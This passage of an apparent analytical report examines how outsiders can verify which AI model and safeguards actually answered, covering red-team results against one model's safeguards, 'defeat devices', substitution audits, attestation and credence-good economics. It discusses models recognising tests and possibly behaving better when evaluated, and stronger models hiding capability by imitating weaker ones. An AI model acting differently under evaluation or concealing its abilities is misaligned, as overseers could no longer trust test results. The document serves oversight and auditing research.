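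Most of the bounty evidence is about a different model. Each model needs its own probe for the first check, though both systems used the same classifier for the second. Anthropic trained the two probes on the same data, but they could still miss different attacks. Participants also had no API access for running automated attacks and could not rewind a conversation after a block. The result makes it less likely that Fable had an easily found weakness, but it is weak evidence about what a patient attacker with better tools could find.

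The UK AISI tested the final launch version of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, which participants in the public bounty did not have. Within a few hours, its testers got answers to individual questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they could not get it to complete long tasks reliably. The UK AISI called these results interim and warned against using the time taken to measure the safeguards' relative strength.

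Small changes to safeguards can also make an attack stop working. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, developed a jailbreak on an earlier version and needed five days to adapt it to the launch configuration, again on Opus 4.8. So a safeguard that survived testing in June might be weaker or stronger after an update. Customers used the exact safeguards that these testers attacked for only about three days before the US government restricted Fable. Fable returned in July with a new classifier.

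### When the tested version looks better

A company can benefit if people test a better version of its model than the one it releases. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) gives an example from April 2025, when Meta submitted a model labeled "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" to LMArena, a website that ranks chat models by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer. The model briefly ranked second, but the Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released to the public was a different model.

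A few days later, LMArena acknowledged the discrepancy and said that Meta had interpreted the submission policy differently than LMArena expected. It published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and announced changes to its rules. The votes were real evidence, but about a different model from the one people could download. The word "Experimental" hinted at this difference, but someone who saw Maverick near the top of the ranking could easily assume that the download would perform as well.

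Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case from another industry. Regulators tested emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car run in place. Volkswagen's software detected the test, which is typically recognizable from patterns of steering and timing, and adjusted the engine to emit less nitrogen oxide than it did on the road.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions from cars as they were driven on the road, in a 2014 study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation. Away from the dynamometer, the software detected no test and left the engine in its normal mode. Without having to find or read the code, the researchers discovered that emissions were much higher than in the laboratory. In response, the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation in 2015.

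The method depends on measuring the same thing in both settings. Few outsiders can do this for Fable 5, because ordinary customers can't use Mythos 5.

### What makes something a defeat device

The legal term for a component like Volkswagen's is a defeat device. Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, adapts it to AI with a definition in three parts:

- **A trigger.** Some measurable property of the input is more common in tests than in use, or the reverse.
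- **A concealed switch.** The system behaves differently when that property is present, and neither the system nor its operator has declared that the property causes the change.
- **A favorable gap.** On the test's stated criterion, the average result in tests is better than the average result in use.

All three are necessary. Ferrara distinguishes the stated criterion from the test's purpose because a defeat device meets the criterion while defeating the purpose. Volkswagen's cars met the NOx limit in the laboratory, but the test was meant to find out how much they polluted on the road. The definition doesn't require intent, so it can also cover behavior that a model learns in training without anyone planning it.

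Ferrara excludes an "honest safety filter" that openly refuses dangerous requests. The paper appeared in May 2026, the month before Fable's launch, and the safeguards in this report's period are less clear-cut than that example. Applying the definition to them gives these results:

| Case | Does the trigger detect a test? | Is the switch concealed? | Is there a favorable gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
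| Fable 5's announced fallback | No, it detects a subject | No | Not in general |
| OpenAI's rerouting to GPT-5.2, February 2026 | No, it detects suspected hacking | Declared as a policy, but most users got no notice | No evidence of one |
| Fable 5's original silent limit | No, it detects work on frontier AI | Declared in the system card, but invisible in the answer | No evidence of one |

The first part of the definition, read literally, is easy to satisfy. If a benchmark contains more biology than ordinary traffic does, the subject of a question gives some evidence of whether it comes from a test. Fable's biology classifier would then count as a trigger, even though it treats identical questions from a benchmark and a customer the same way. The other two parts of the definition have to exclude such cases.

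A little algebra shows when a subject-based fallback would produce a favorable gap. Let *t* be the share of test questions that the classifiers flag and *u* the share they flag in ordinary use. Let *a* be the main model's score on the questions it answers and *b* the fallback's score on the rest, and suppose both scores are the same in tests and in use. Then:

test score − score in use = (*u* − *t*) × (*a* − *b*)

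If the main model scores higher than the fallback, the test score exceeds the score in ordinary use only when the classifiers flag a smaller share of the test than of ordinary use. On Terminal-Bench, the safeguards fired in 20.9% of Fable's trials, compared with fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions. Trials and sessions are different units, but if the main model scored 20 points higher than the fallback, those rates would make the test score about 3 points lower than the score in use.

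A favorable gap can still appear for some customers. On a benchmark with no flagged questions, the score is *a*. Under the same assumptions, a biologist whose questions fall back 80% of the time would get results 16 points worse. The score could badly mislead the biologist, but the fallback is not a defeat device under Ferrara's definition as long as the company has announced it.

A classifier that sends biology questions to a weaker fallback model could, with a small change, make the version tested differ from the version served. Suppose the company secretly exempted questions from a famous biology benchmark, or the accounts of well-known testers. The exempted questions would reach the stronger model, while comparable questions from everyone else would go to the fallback. The subject of a question would no longer determine which model answered it, and the published score would describe a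 service that ordinary customers could not get.

### Concealment without a rigged test

OpenAI's rerouting and Fable's silent limit are harder to classify because the companies declared the policies but didn't tell most users when they were being applied. Read literally, Ferrara's definition doesn't count a switch as concealed if the operator has declared it. But Ferrara's example of a switch that isn't concealed is both declared and visible, so it doesn't settle how to classify a safeguard that is only declared. A paragraph in the system card was a poor substitute for telling users that Fable had weakened the answer they were reading.

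Even if that counts as concealment, neither safeguard clearly rigged a test in the company's favor. A tester running a hacking benchmark on GPT-5.3-Codex would probably have ended up with GPT-5.2 more often than an ordinary programmer, which would have made the newer model look worse. Fable's silent limit would also have lowered its score on an outsider's test of AI research skills. Customers doing the same work would have received the same weakened help.

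A low score is sometimes the favorable result. If an outsider had tested Fable to learn whether it could dangerously speed up AI research, the silent limit would have made it look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than the model Anthropic's staff were using. Fable could have met the stated criterion with a low score, even though the test was meant to measure the underlying model. If "use" includes Anthropic's internal work, the limit comes much closer to a defeat device in this case. Anthropic's formal assessment avoided the problem by testing Mythos 5, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested a pre-release snapshot of that model.

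A test can also mislead without a hidden switch, as happened with Maverick. The version tested on LMArena and the version Meta released were separate models, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the tested one's name. Using the tested model's rank to judge the released one misled people. Ferrara classifies Maverick as a defeat device, with the route to LMArena as the trigger, but nothing inside the released model detected a test. Fable's silent limit was better hidden from users, but it gave Anthropic no comparable boost on a public leaderboard.

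A model's weights can also contain a trigger, which no label or log would record. The UK AISI gave Mythos 5 pairs of records, one from real use and one an artificial copy, and asked it to identify the real one. Anthropic reports that it was right 84% of the time, up from 72% for the earlier Mythos Preview. A model that can tell tests from real use could behave better when it recognizes a test, even if the tested and served versions are identical. This ability would supply the trigger, but a defeat device also needs a switch and a gap. When Anthropic altered Mythos 5's activations to make it less aware of being tested, its behavior did not change dramatically. The UK AISI remained cautious because a model might act on such awareness without mentioning it.

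## Detecting or proving from outside which model answered

A customer who suspects that a model other than the one named is answering can look for signs in the answers, or ask the company for evidence about the computation that produced them. Anyone can study the answers, but the best methods need the named model's weights, which Anthropic and OpenAI don't release for their strongest models. Evidence about the computation can be much more conclusive, but only the company can supply it.

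### The auditor's problem

Language models choose their words partly at random, so each model has its own probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. Let *P* be the distribution for the named model and *R* the distribution for a substitute. If the company uses the substitute for a share ρ of requests, the auditor's sample comes from a mixture of the two:

*Q* = (1 − ρ) · *P* + ρ · *R*

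The auditor has to decide whether ρ is zero. A test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags an honest service, and its power is how often it flags a service that substitutes models. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) set out the problem in roughly this form in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, with a focus on companies that run other developers' models and might save money by secretly using a cheaper one.

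The formula also covers a silent limit, with *R* as the weakened version of the same model. But it assumes that substitution happens at random, whereas a safety classifier triggers it based on the content of the request. For Fable 5 at launch, ρ was close to 1 for many biology questions and close to 0 for most programming questions. An auditor who sends only everyday questions could correctly find no substitution in those and still miss all the substitution in other requests.

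### Comparing the text

Cai and colleagues tested several methods on open models, whose weights anyone can download. In most of their tests the substitute was a quantized copy, which stores the same weights less precisely to save memory.

One method trains a classifier on text from two models and uses it to identify which one wrote a new sample. Earlier researchers reached about 98% accuracy on unrelated models and about 80% on larger and smaller models from the same series. On quantized copies, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

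Asking the model what it is works even less well. Models often named their family and developer, but they correctly answered fewer than 5% of direct questions about technical details such as size. A hidden instruction telling the model that it was Meta's LLaMA usually made it misidentify itself.

A third method, model equality testing, compares a batch of answers from the service with a batch from a trusted copy of the model. It measures how often answers match token by token within each batch and between the two. It then shuffles the batches together many times to see how large a difference chance would produce. When a quantized copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate.

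Benchmark scores barely distinguished models from their quantized copies. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on the MMLU knowledge test and its quantized copy scored 77.84%, while the copy did better on GPQA Diamond. A company could also recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the model it claims to be serving.

The most sensitive method uses log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote. The auditor runs the same text through a local copy of the model and compares the two sets of log-probabilities. The comparison can detect even quantization, though differences in hardware and software add noise. The auditor needs the model's weights and an API that returns log-probabilities, which Anthropic's did not in March 2025.

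These results are discouraging, but quantization is an unusually subtle change. A fallback from Fable to Opus 4.8 should change the text more.

### A likelihood test that needs the weights

Honest companies can run the same model with different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test to tolerate such differences. It needs only text from the service, but the auditor must have the named model's weights. It has three steps:

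1. The auditor runs each answer through a local copy of the model. For each token, the surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The answer's score is its total surprisal minus the expected total, divided by the standard deviation:

   *z* = Σ(surprisal − expected surprisal) / √Σ(variance)

2. The auditor finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch add up to about zero. This removes most of the effect of the company's settings, because those shift all the answers together.

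3. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than honest settings would explain, the test flags the service. In batches of 200, the limit was between 5 and 8 answers.

Mei and colleagues tested 26 services that appeared to be running Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B honestly, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each. When they then substituted answers from other models for 10% of 200 requests, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and the median detection rate was 99%. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API fees and took a few minutes of computing.

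The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model, Qwen3.6-27B. When its answers came from the developer's own platform, the test caught at most 7% of cases with long answers, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them substituted. This substitution is also the one most like a company falling back to its own older model.

The test can also detect hidden instructions. One service openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A silent limit that worked by modifying prompts might leave a similar trace, but the auditor would still have to work out whether the cause was an ordinary system prompt, a safeguard or another model. Nobody outside Anthropic could run the test on Fable.

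### Tests that use a trusted service as the reference

An auditor who doesn't have a model's weights can use samples from a trusted service instead. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe a test called IRIS, in which the auditor asks models for random numbers. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each is biased in its own way. The auditor learns these biases from the trusted service and then looks for answers that don't match them.

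IRIS was tested on 17 models available through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models. With 80 requests, 30% of them answered by a substitute model, it detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures leave out 54 of the 272 pairs of models, many of them close relatives, because the test couldn't separate them well.

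The number of requests needed to detect substitution depends on ρ, the share of requests answered by the substitute model, and on how distinctive the substitute's answers are. If some of them are answers the named model would almost never give, the number grows in proportion to 1/ρ. In one analysis, IRIS needed about 64 requests to detect 5% substitution and 8 to detect 40%. If the two models' answers overlap heavily, the number grows in proportion to 1/ρ². Extrapolating from the 5% result to ρ = 0.03% gives about 10,700 requests under 1/ρ scaling and 1.8 million under 1/ρ² scaling.

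Auditors can check a reseller against the developer's official API. *KBF* (2026) describes a test of this kind that caught all 155 substitutions tried across 16 commercial models, with no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. If the developer is under suspicion, its official API can't serve as the trusted reference.

An auditor could still check Fable for undisclosed switches to Opus 4.8, because Anthropic also sells Opus 4.8 under its own name. Samples of Fable could come from subjects that the safeguards don't affect. Requests for random numbers would not trigger a biology classifier, so the auditor would have to add biology text before them and allow for the chance that this text changes Fable's number choices even without a switch. For a silent limit, the auditor would have no confirmed sample of the weakened model, or of the full model answering the affected questions.

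### Watermarks in reasoning summaries

Some services show a short summary of the model's reasoning beside the answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding a watermark in that summary. The system, SUMMARK, requires the developer's cooperation at the start but no access to the company's servers during an audit.

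The auditor uses a secret key to choose about 30% of the vocabulary for each model, with limited overlap between models. The auditor then trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often in summaries. To check a summary, the auditor counts those words and compares the total with the named model's usual count.

SUMMARK gives a verdict on each summary, whereas the other tests need a batch of answers. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected on average 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics, 97.5% on general problems and 100% on programming. The models were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Translating the summaries into another language and back cut average detection on mathematics to 79%. An attacker who trained a substitute to imitate watermarked summaries got 62.9% of the forgeries accepted in the worst case.

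The watermark shows only which model wrote the summary. A company could have the named model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer. A silent limit could also weaken the answer while leaving the watermark intact.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Could the public use it on Fable? |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, equality test or IRIS | Trusted samples of the named model | Only for switches to a model sold separately |
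| Asking the model its name | Nothing | Yes, but the answer is unreliable |
| Benchmark score | A comparable score for the named model | Yes, but small changes are hard to see |
| Log-probabilities | The weights, and an API that reveals the numbers | No |
| API-TAIL | The weights | No |
| SUMMARK | The developer's help in setting it up | Only through an auditor Anthropic works with |

### How many requests a test needs

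Suppose a hidden safeguard affects 0.03% of requests, Anthropic's estimate for Fable's silent limit, and an auditor sends requests that resemble ordinary traffic. The chance that all *n* of them miss the safeguard is 0.9997ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, this has to fall to 5%:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9997) ≈ 9,985

So the auditor needs about 10,000 requests, but far fewer if they all concern the suspected subject. If the safeguard affects 3% of requests about training large models, 99 such requests are enough, and if it affects 30%, nine are enough.

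An auditor can trigger a safeguard without noticing it. A single notice is enough to identify a visible fallback, but a single answer weakened without notice looks like an ordinary mistake. To detect this kind of weakening, the auditor has to show that answers are worse on average by comparing tasks done with the safeguard to tasks done without it.

Suppose the full model solves 80% of the tasks and the weakened one solves 75%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, gives the number of tasks per arm:

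*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.75)² ≈ 1,090

The total is about 2,180 tasks if the safeguard acts on every task in its arm. If it acts on only a tenth of them, the average drop shrinks to half a point and each arm needs about 101,000 tasks.

Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce the number needed. If only the full model solves 10% of the tasks and only the weakened model solves another 5%, about 470 tasks would be enough, with each version attempting every task once.

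A university group could run a few hundred difficult programming tasks, but the public has no model without safeguards to compare against. For Fable 5, that model would be Mythos 5.

A possible workaround is to describe the same engineering problem in two ways, once as part of training a frontier model and once as a student exercise. If Fable did worse on the first version and other models didn't, that would be evidence of a limit that depends on the subject. It would be weaker evidence than a direct comparison, because the wording might affect Fable's answers for other reasons, and a classifier might still detect that the student exercise is related to frontier model training.

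### Why exact imitation leaves no trace

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that if a stronger model imitates a weaker one exactly, an evaluator who sees only behavior can't tell them apart, no matter how many tests they run.

Mahran describes a model by the distinctions it draws. A model that can't distinguish two inputs has to answer both in the same way. Suppose a strong model can distinguish four related chemicals, while a weak one only sorts them into two kinds. The strong model can identify which of the two kinds a chemical belongs to and give the weak model's answer. The weak model can't imitate the strong one, because it can't distinguish two chemicals of the same kind. Tests can therefore show that a model draws a distinction, but unless the model cooperates, they can't show that it doesn't.

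The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The model's answer depends only on the current input, with no memory of earlier requests.
- Any random number used to choose the words counts as part of the input.
- The strong model draws every distinction that the weak one does.
- The imitation is exact. Mahran proves that such an imitation exists, but not that a real model could work it out.

A model trying to hide an ability might find it very hard to imitate a weaker model exactly, but a company can get the same result by sending the request to the weaker model. If every request in a subject falls back to Opus 4.8, the answers are the same whether the model behind the safeguard is far more capable than Opus or no better.

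The substitution tests are still useful because they address a different question. An auditor with genuine samples of the named model can detect that the answers came from something else. Mahran's result applies when the auditor wants to know whether a stronger model exists behind weak answers.

A model with a silent limit like Fable's probably wouldn't answer exactly like any other model, so its answers might look odd. Mahran points out that odd answers aren't evidence of concealment on their own, since a model with no hidden limit could have the same strengths and weaknesses. If Fable were excellent at mathematics but poor at designing training systems, an auditor would need to know how an unrestricted model of its kind normally performs to judge whether the gap suggested a hidden limit.

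Real services also differ from the model in the proof because earlier requests can affect later responses. Other evidence can help, such as the slower responses and the log that exposed OpenAI's rerouting in February. Mahran shows that if an evaluator checks several sources of evidence against each other, someone who controls one source can hide only what all the others miss. But when the company controls the answers, the logs and the response speed, an outsider has little left to check.

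### Committing to a model

Attestation is a way to show which model answered without guessing from the answers. It usually starts with a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file of model weights. Changing even one weight gives a different hash. A company can publish the hash at launch while keeping the weights secret. If it later swaps in different weights, their hash won't match the published one.

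A published hash commits a company to a particular model, but it doesn't show that the model produced a given answer. The company needs trusted hardware or a cryptographic proof to show that.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that the machine's other software can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how this protection can extend to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models. When the system starts, the hardware measures the software it loads and signs the measurement with a key traceable to the manufacturer. The GPU also supplies its own signed report. A customer's program can check the signatures and compare the measurements with published values before it sends a request.

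The measurement covers the software present at launch. If the weights load later, that software has to check their hash and run them only if it matches the expected value. Outsiders also need to know what the measured software does, so Cai and colleagues argue that the company would have to use open-source components.

These protections add little overhead to running a model. With Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 GPU, Cai and colleagues found that they reduced output by 15% for a single request but only 3% for 64 at once. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), reports an overhead of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and almost none for one with 70 billion. Swapping models can be slower under these protections, according to earlier research described in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). That could delay a fallback unless the company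 keeps the substitute running on other machines.

Trusted hardware is weakest against someone who can physically tamper with the machine. *OTRO* (2026) says it protects against physical attacks, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that recent designs have given up some of that protection for speed. This is a serious limitation here because the AI company, or a cloud company it pays, has physical access to the machines. Users would have to trust the chip manufacturer and whoever guards the data center.

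*OTRO* reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google are building services on this hardware, mainly to keep users' data private. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, offers something similar. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company plans to release the software that runs its models so that auditors can check that it doesn't record or leak customers' data. The same hardware could identify which model answered, but only if the company published the model's hash and gave customers a way to check it.

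### Proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation followed a stated program without revealing private data such as the weights. The company writes the model's calculations as a very large set of equations. It commits to the weights, runs the model and records the intermediate results. It then produces a short proof that all the equations hold. A customer can usually check this proof in seconds, and nobody has to trust the hardware.

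Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that producing the proof is slow because it has to account for every intermediate value and uses arithmetic that AI chips aren't built for. In their measurements, proving the computation for one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model took 249 to 341 times as long as running it.

Identifying a model from its output alone is unreliable, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), which describes how a developer could instead commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. In November 2026 Anthropic released a faster prototype called FlashProve. It works on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95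 times.

Other researchers save time by checking only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a system that commits to all the intermediate values but reveals only those on a path through the network, so its assurance comes from spot checks.

The table includes zkLLM, DeepProve and Attestable, three other systems that Xia and colleagues reviewed. The figures come from different machines and settings, so they can be compared only roughly.

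| System | Model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 86 tokens proved per minute |
| Attestable (company blog post) | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens proved per second |
| FlashProve | Mixture-of-experts models | 70–95 times overhead |
| Lightweight spot checks | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 5.8 milliseconds to commit; proof of about 3.4 megabytes |
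| Trusted hardware | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 3–15% less output |

At FlashProve's overhead, proving every answer would be far too expensive for a popular service. Proving a random 1% would add roughly 70% to 95% to the computing bill, and proving 0.1% would add 7% to 9.5%. The company would have to commit to each computation before learning which answers it must prove. Otherwise, it could run the right model only for those answers. Rare substitutions would also take many random checks to catch. If the company used a different model for 0.03% of its answers, customers would need about 10,000 proofs for a 95% chance of catching one substitution. Letting customers choose which answers to check would help if they had reason to suspect particular answers.

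Mistakes in the software can also undermine a proof. In the version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues tested, the proof wasn't properly tied to the values of the weights, so it still passed when they changed only those values. The provers they measured also replace the model's usual numbers with integers or fixed-point numbers, so a company would have to serve the converted model or show that the difference doesn't matter.

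### What the attested program has to include

An attestation can show which program ran, but not whether the program is as capable or safe as the company says. If a company commits to a mediocre model, the proofs will be correct, but they will show only that this model answered.

Some proofs get closer to a capability claim. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way to prove a committed model's score on text that an auditor chooses, using the same measure as in training. A check on 512 tokens took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. A good score is still far from proof that a model can find software flaws or resist jailbreaks.

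Attestation would be more useful for connecting a test to a product. If an outside tester examined a system with a certain hash, and customers could confirm that they were using a system with the same hash, they would know that the tester's results were about the same program. For this to work, the hash has to cover the safeguards too. Suppose the company proves only that a model with the published weights turned some input into some output:

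| Change | Would this proof reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Fallback to another model | Yes, because the weights would not match |
| Hidden instruction added to the prompt | Only if the proof ties the input to the user's own message |
| Steering vector | Yes, unless the program being proved allows one |
| Extra trained weights (PEFT) | Yes, unless the program allows weights outside the commitment |
| Filter that edits the finished answer | Only if the proof covers the text the user receives |

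The attested program therefore has to cover everything from the user's request to the answer, including the system prompt, the classifiers, the routing rules, any steering or added weights, and every fallback model. The company could keep the details secret and publish only hashes. If Anthropic had done this, the hash of Fable's biology classifier would have changed when the company retrained it in August. Outsiders could have confirmed the date of the update, but not what it did.

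A zero-knowledge proof can show that the committed system, including its safeguards, handled a request without revealing whether a classifier fired. A company could therefore use a hidden safeguard to weaken some answers, not tell users which ones, and still prove that every answer came from the approved system. Users could identify the weakened answers from the proof only if it also revealed which model answered and which safeguards acted.

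The program can also treat people differently while its hash stays the same, for example by using their account records. Volkswagen's cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so its hash would have matched in both places.

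## Why buyers cannot judge what they received

Few customers will run a statistical audit or check a cryptographic proof. Most judge a model by its answers, but for many questions they can't tell whether an answer is right, whether another model would have given a better one, or which model wrote it.

Economists call a product with this problem a credence good. An older classification separated search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can judge by inspecting them, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge by using them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added goods whose quality or suitability buyers can't judge even after using them. Repairs are a typical example. A driver whose car runs again after a repair still doesn't know whether the car needed the new part on the bill, or whether the mechanic fitted one.

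Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, point out that economists use the term "credence good" for two problems. A driver whose car has been repaired can see that it works but doesn't know what it needed. Someone who buys organic vegetables knows what they want but can't tell from eating them whether they got it. A Fable 5 customer can have both problems, because they may not know whether a question needs Fable or whether an answer under Fable's name came from Fable at full strength.

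Buyers can easily judge other parts of the service, such as its speed. *The Graded Kilobyte* (Sarantinos, 2026), a proposal for a commodity market in AI answers, describes those answers as largely but not entirely a credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it, because buyers do notice some defects.

### Undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, use a simple model of such markets. A customer has either a minor problem or a major one. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, while an expensive treatment fixes both. The seller diagnoses the problem, but the customer never sees the diagnosis. This gives the seller three ways to cheat:

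| | At a garage | With an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | The mechanic adds oil when the car needs a new engine | A weaker model answers a question that only the stronger one could solve |
| Overtreatment | The mechanic replaces the engine when the car only needs oil | The strongest model does a job that a cheaper one would do equally well |
| Overcharging | The mechanic adds oil and bills for an engine | The company charges Fable's price for an answer from Opus |

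A customer is satisfied with any car repair that fixes the problem, including an unnecessarily expensive one. The customer notices only undertreatment, because the car still doesn't work.

Customers of AI models often overtreat themselves by paying for more than they need. Sarantinos argues that buyers who can't judge quality send every request to the most expensive model, even for a trivial summary. Fable's original silent limit was closer to undertreatment, although the same model produced the answers. An announced fallback can also give a customer an inadequate answer, but the customer then knows to try elsewhere.

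Dulleck and Kerschbamer study two institutions that can constrain sellers. Under verifiability, the buyer can see and prove which treatment the seller supplied, which rules out overcharging. A mechanic who leaves the old part in the car's trunk provides such evidence. Under liability, the seller must solve the buyer's problem, which rules out undertreatment. Warranties have a similar effect.

In theory, either liability or verifiability is enough to make sellers supply the right treatment, provided that customers are alike and must accept treatment from the seller who diagnoses them. Liability still allows overcharging, but that only moves money from the buyer to the seller. Under verifiability, a seller who earns the same profit on both treatments has no financial reason to supply the wrong one. Buyers can work out the seller's incentives from the prices, so sellers do best by setting equal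 margins.

This requires buyers to know the seller's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit is a very strong assumption. AI customers can see the price of a token but not what the company spends to produce it.

### What the company earns from each model

At launch, Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5 and $25 for Opus 4.8. Suppose producing those tokens costs Anthropic $20 with Fable and $10 with Opus. These production costs are invented for illustration.

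| Model that answers | Cost | Margin if the customer pays $50 either way | Margin with verified billing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $20 | $30 | $30 |
| Opus 4.8 | $10 | $40 | $15 |

If customers can't see which model answered, the company earns an extra $10 per million tokens by secretly using Opus instead of Fable. With verified billing, it loses $15 by switching to Opus. It then has a financial reason to avoid unnecessary fallbacks, but also to sell Fable to people who would do just as well with Opus. The margins would be equal if the price difference matched the $10 difference in cost, for example by raising Opus to $40 or lowering Fable to $35.

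Verified billing makes fallbacks unprofitable only if Fable's production cost exceeds Opus's by less than $25 per million tokens. If Fable cost $40 and Opus $10, the margins would be $10 and $15, and the company would gain from a fallback even if it billed honestly. A shortage of computing power could have a similar effect, because each Fable answer would use capacity that the company could have sold to someone else.

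Under a flat monthly subscription, the customer pays the same whichever model answers, so the company saves $10 on each million tokens it moves from Fable to Opus, even if a notice announces the switch. Letting customers verify which model answered prevents overcharging here, but the company still has a reason to undertreat them by using the cheaper model.

A silent limit that keeps Fable running saves the company little or nothing on computing. The margin stays at about $30, and the company earns it twice if a poor answer makes the customer ask again. The company may lose more than that if the customer eventually leaves.

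### How Anthropic bills fallbacks and refusals

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes the rules for Anthropic's API at launch. Those rules were much closer to verified billing than to charging $50 either way.

If a classifier blocks a request before the model produces any output, Anthropic doesn't charge for the input. If Opus 4.8 then answers, Anthropic charges for the input at a discount. Normally, a developer who switches models mid-conversation pays 1.25 or 2 times the base input price for the new model to process and store the earlier text. After a fallback to Opus, Anthropic charges as if Opus had already stored that text, so that text costs a tenth of the base price.

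The API's record also counts each model's tokens separately. One sample record shows no output tokens from Fable and 264 from Opus. Those 264 tokens would cost about 0.7 cents at Opus's launch price and 1.3 cents at Fable's. Bricken and colleagues say a retry costs the same as if the developer had used Opus from the start, which implies that the output is billed at Opus's rate, though they don't state the rate.

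Customers can still lose money. The waiver for blocked requests doesn't apply once the model has started to answer. In a long task, a customer may also have paid for several completed steps before a classifier blocks the next one, as in the late refusals that LatchBio found.

Developers get the discount on input automatically when Anthropic's servers handle the fallback or they use Anthropic's fallback software. Developers who write their own retry code have to claim it with a credit token from the refusal. They must send the new request within five minutes, from the same organization and workspace, with identical instructions, messages and tools. Otherwise, they may pay 12.5 or 20 times as much for the stored part of the input.

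The record is useful only if the customer reads it. Bricken and colleagues warn that a business will get its usage statistics wrong if it logs the model it requested instead of the one that answered. The record also comes from the seller, so it doesn't meet economists' standard of verifiability, which requires that the buyer can prove what the seller supplied.

These billing rules apply when a classifier blocks a request. The silent limit on AI development didn't block anything, so none of the discounts would have applied. The customer would presumably have paid the full Fable price for an answer that Anthropic had deliberately weakened.

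### Testing the two institutions

Dulleck and colleagues tested liability and verifiability in an experiment with 936 undergraduates, who each played a buyer or a seller for 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer had a 50% chance of needing the expensive treatment. A treatment was worth 10 points to the buyer if it worked and nothing if it didn't. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one 6. Sellers priced each treatment at a whole number of points from 1 to 11. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points. Four points were worth one euro.

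With neither institution, selfish behavior should make the market collapse. The seller always supplies the cheap treatment and charges the higher price, *p*. Since this treatment works only half the time, the buyer expects to gain:

0.5 × 10 − *p*

That is better than 1.6 points only if *p* is 3 or less. But at a price of 3, the seller earns 1 point and would do better not to trade. With either institution, by contrast, everyone should trade and every buyer should get the right treatment.

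These are the results when the experimenters matched buyers and sellers at random and buyers couldn't recognize a seller they had met before:

| | Neither | Verifiability only | Liability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Possible gains from trade achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Undertreatment of buyers who needed the expensive treatment | 53% | 60% | Ruled out | Ruled out |
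| Overcharging of buyers who needed the cheap treatment | 88% | Ruled out | 75% | Ruled out |
| Buyer's average points per round | 1.00 | 1.06 | 2.12 | 2.37 |

Liability worked about as well as the theory predicted, but verifiability alone made almost no difference. Without liability, buyers on average earned less than the 1.6 points they could have had by never trading. The market didn't collapse completely, partly because some sellers were honest. With neither liability nor verifiability, 27% of sellers supplied the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

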